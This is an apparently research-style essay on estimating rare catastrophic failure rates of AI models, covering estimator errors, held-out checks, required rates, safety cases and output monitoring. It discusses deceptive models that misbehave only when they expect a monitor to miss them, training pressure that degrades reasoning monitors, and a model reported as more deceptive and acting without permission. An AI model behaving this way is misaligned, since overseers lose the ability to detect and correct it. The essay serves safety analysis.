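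An estimator that assumes independence can do worse. Suppose a catastrophe requires three features, each of which independently occurs in 1% of runs, so the true rate and the estimate are both one in a million. Training might make each feature occur in only one run in 100,000, but always together with the other two. The estimate, the product of the three frequencies, would fall by a factor of a billion to 10⁻¹⁵, while the true rate would rise tenfold to one in 100,000. Ten thousand test runs would still have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe.

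A developer could check whether training has exploited errors in the estimate by using a held-out estimator, which plays no part in training and makes different assumptions. If the estimate used in training falls by a factor of a million and the held-out one barely changes, training has probably exploited an error. If both fall, that is more reassuring, but only to the extent that the two methods miss different things. The developer can't keep retraining until the held-out estimate looks good, because that would make it part of the training signal.

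Importance sampling is a natural choice for the held-out method because it can show that another estimate is too low. If an activation method gives one in a trillion and importance sampling finds failures that account for an estimated one in 100 million, the activation method's estimate is too low by a factor of at least about 500, with 95% confidence. If importance sampling finds no failures, the activation method could still be wrong. A more demanding test would be to plant triggers of known frequency in small models, train the models to lower the estimate, and check whether the estimate still reflects the planted failures.

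The experiments of Zhao and colleagues show how easily this kind of check can be left out. In the DistilGPT2 test, a toxicity classifier supplied the reward and a separate word list defined a bad output, which provided a modest independent check. In the two larger tests, the same reward model supplied the training signal and decided which outputs counted as bad, so responses that fooled it would have counted as successes.

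Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, provides some related evidence. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded this reasoning in some training runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less informative. Accidental grading in a few runs is much weaker pressure than training a model directly on a risk estimate.

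### From a tolerated number of failures to a required rate

Before deploying a model, the developer decides how many failures would be acceptable on average over all the model's uses. If that number is m and the model will be used N times, the failure rate must be at most m/N. For example, accepting an average of one failure over a billion uses requires a failure rate of at most one in a billion.

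An average of one catastrophe is far too many, so it makes more sense to set a limit δ on the chance of any failure. If the N uses are independent, the required rate is −ln(1 − δ)/N, which is close to δ/N when δ is small. The table shows the required rates for a billion uses, and what happens if the estimate equals the required rate but the true rate is ten times higher.

| Accepted chance of at least one failure | Required failure rate | Actual chance if the true rate is ten times higher |
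| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7 in 10 billion | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 billion | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 in a trillion | 1% |

Underestimating the number of uses by a factor of ten has the same effect. The limit also has to account for other deployments. If a hundred models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 63%.

A tenfold error is realistic. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested its method on GPT-2, estimating the probabilities of events rarer than one in 10 million from 128 samples each, after training the proposal. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. This is a good result for such rare events, but a developer who aimed for a 1% chance of failure and had an estimate 16 times too low would face a chance of about 15%.

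The obvious precaution is to demand an estimate ten times below the required rate. However, Parulekar and Liu note that overestimates cause false alarms and can lead auditors to look in the wrong places. With a tenfold margin, a developer would reject a model that exactly met the required rate, even if the estimate were perfect.

Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor don't cancel out. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be a tenth of the estimate, equal to it, or ten times the estimate. The expected number of failures is then 3.7 times what the estimate implies, because the highest possibility accounts for most of the average.

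As with the presumption of independence, the chance that the assumptions are wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. If the estimate is one in 100 billion but there is a 1% chance that the true rate is one in a million, the developer should expect about ten failures in a billion uses, on average. The developer would need evidence for the assumptions, because a more precise estimate based on them wouldn't help.

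### Telling a deceptive model from a harmless one

ARC doesn't think its estimates have to be this accurate to detect deception, because it expects a deceptive model to fail far more often than a harmless one. ARC therefore only has to notice that a model might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, and doesn't need to work out how often a harmless model would fail by chance.

Suppose a deceptive model gives itself away by producing a certain plan once in 10 billion inputs, and a harmless one would produce the same plan once in 10³⁰. A developer who treats any estimated probability above 10⁻²⁰ as a warning can tell them apart even if the estimates are wrong by almost a factor of 10 billion in either direction, whereas an error of a factor of 10 was already serious for the release decision above.

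The argument assumes that the gap also appears in the estimates, so the input distribution must include some opportunities for the deceptive model to act, and the detector must catch some of its actions. To prevent false alarms, Wu and Hilton call for a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model couldn't meet it "by accident".

The estimator's errors must also be smaller than the difference between the two models' probabilities. If an independence assumption wrongly adds one in a million to every estimate, models with true probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ both get an estimate of about one in a million. The same error causes a problem in training, because completely removing the deceptive behaviour from the 10⁻¹⁰ model would lower its estimate by only 0.01%.

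This kind of warning also loses its value if the developer responds by training the model to lower the estimate. The model may then have stopped being deceptive, or it may still be deceptive in a way the estimator no longer detects. A developer who wants to use an estimate as an alarm therefore has a good reason to give up using it in training.

### What safety cases say about rare failures

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. An estimated failure rate could support one step in such an argument, alongside evidence about the expected number of uses, the input distribution and the detector.

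In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover training but not deployment. They recommend cleaning up training data, strengthening the sandboxes that isolate models, and monitoring live runs with a system that catches a high share of misaligned actions. They also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that block further progress. The article mentions neither an estimate of a rare failure's probability nor a maximum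 failure rate.

The published figures on particular models don't fill this gap. For instance, if the 0.0% in the GPT-6 Astra report is rounded, it could stand for any share below one in 2,000.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also rested on failures common enough to show up in tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would press on with tasks without asking permission. A developer can act on results like these without a rare-event method, but such a method would matter for a model that passed the same tests.

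A probability estimate also covers only the events that someone has thought to define. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how internal use of a model revealed kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had not captured. Precise estimates for the events already defined would have given no warning of these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

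Until the methods have a better record, an AI developer could limit how much its safety case relies on them. It could follow the example of the British nuclear guidelines by not relying on any estimate below a fixed rate, and get the remaining safety from limits on what the model can do.

### Why not check every output?

If a detector can recognise catastrophic outputs, running it on every output and blocking whatever it flags seems simpler than estimating how often the model fails. The developer would then not need the estimate.

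ARC first replies that this would take too many resources, since a thorough detector may work much longer on an action than the model did. If a check takes 20 times as much computation as the answer, checking every answer multiplies the total computation by 21. Checking 100,000 answers once, before release, takes little computation by comparison.

Developers have nevertheless moved towards checking almost everything, at least with monitors that use less compute. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including all internal deployments that use tools. Checking can take little compute if most of it is shallow. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators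 to study more closely.

This weakens ARC's point about cost but doesn't make estimates unnecessary. OpenAI designed that system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and an agent can do a lot in that time. A monitor that reports an action afterwards limits the damage but doesn't prevent the first harmful step.

A fast monitor will also miss some failures. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million uses and the monitor misses 1% of failures. If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what the monitor will miss, one failure in a billion uses gets through. If the model misbehaves only when it predicts that the monitor will miss it, nearly every failure gets through and the rate is about a hundred times higher. A developer could estimate this rate before release by defining the target event as an output that the slow, thorough detector flags and the fast monitor doesn't.

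ARC's second reply concerns cases where blocking an action could itself be catastrophic because there is no safe action to fall back on. Matolcsi mentions AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure or an autonomous military unit. If a model is managing a power grid during an emergency, stopping it halfway may cause the blackout that the operators wanted to avoid. They would need to know in advance the probability that the detector would intervene, Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], which in this case should include false alarms.
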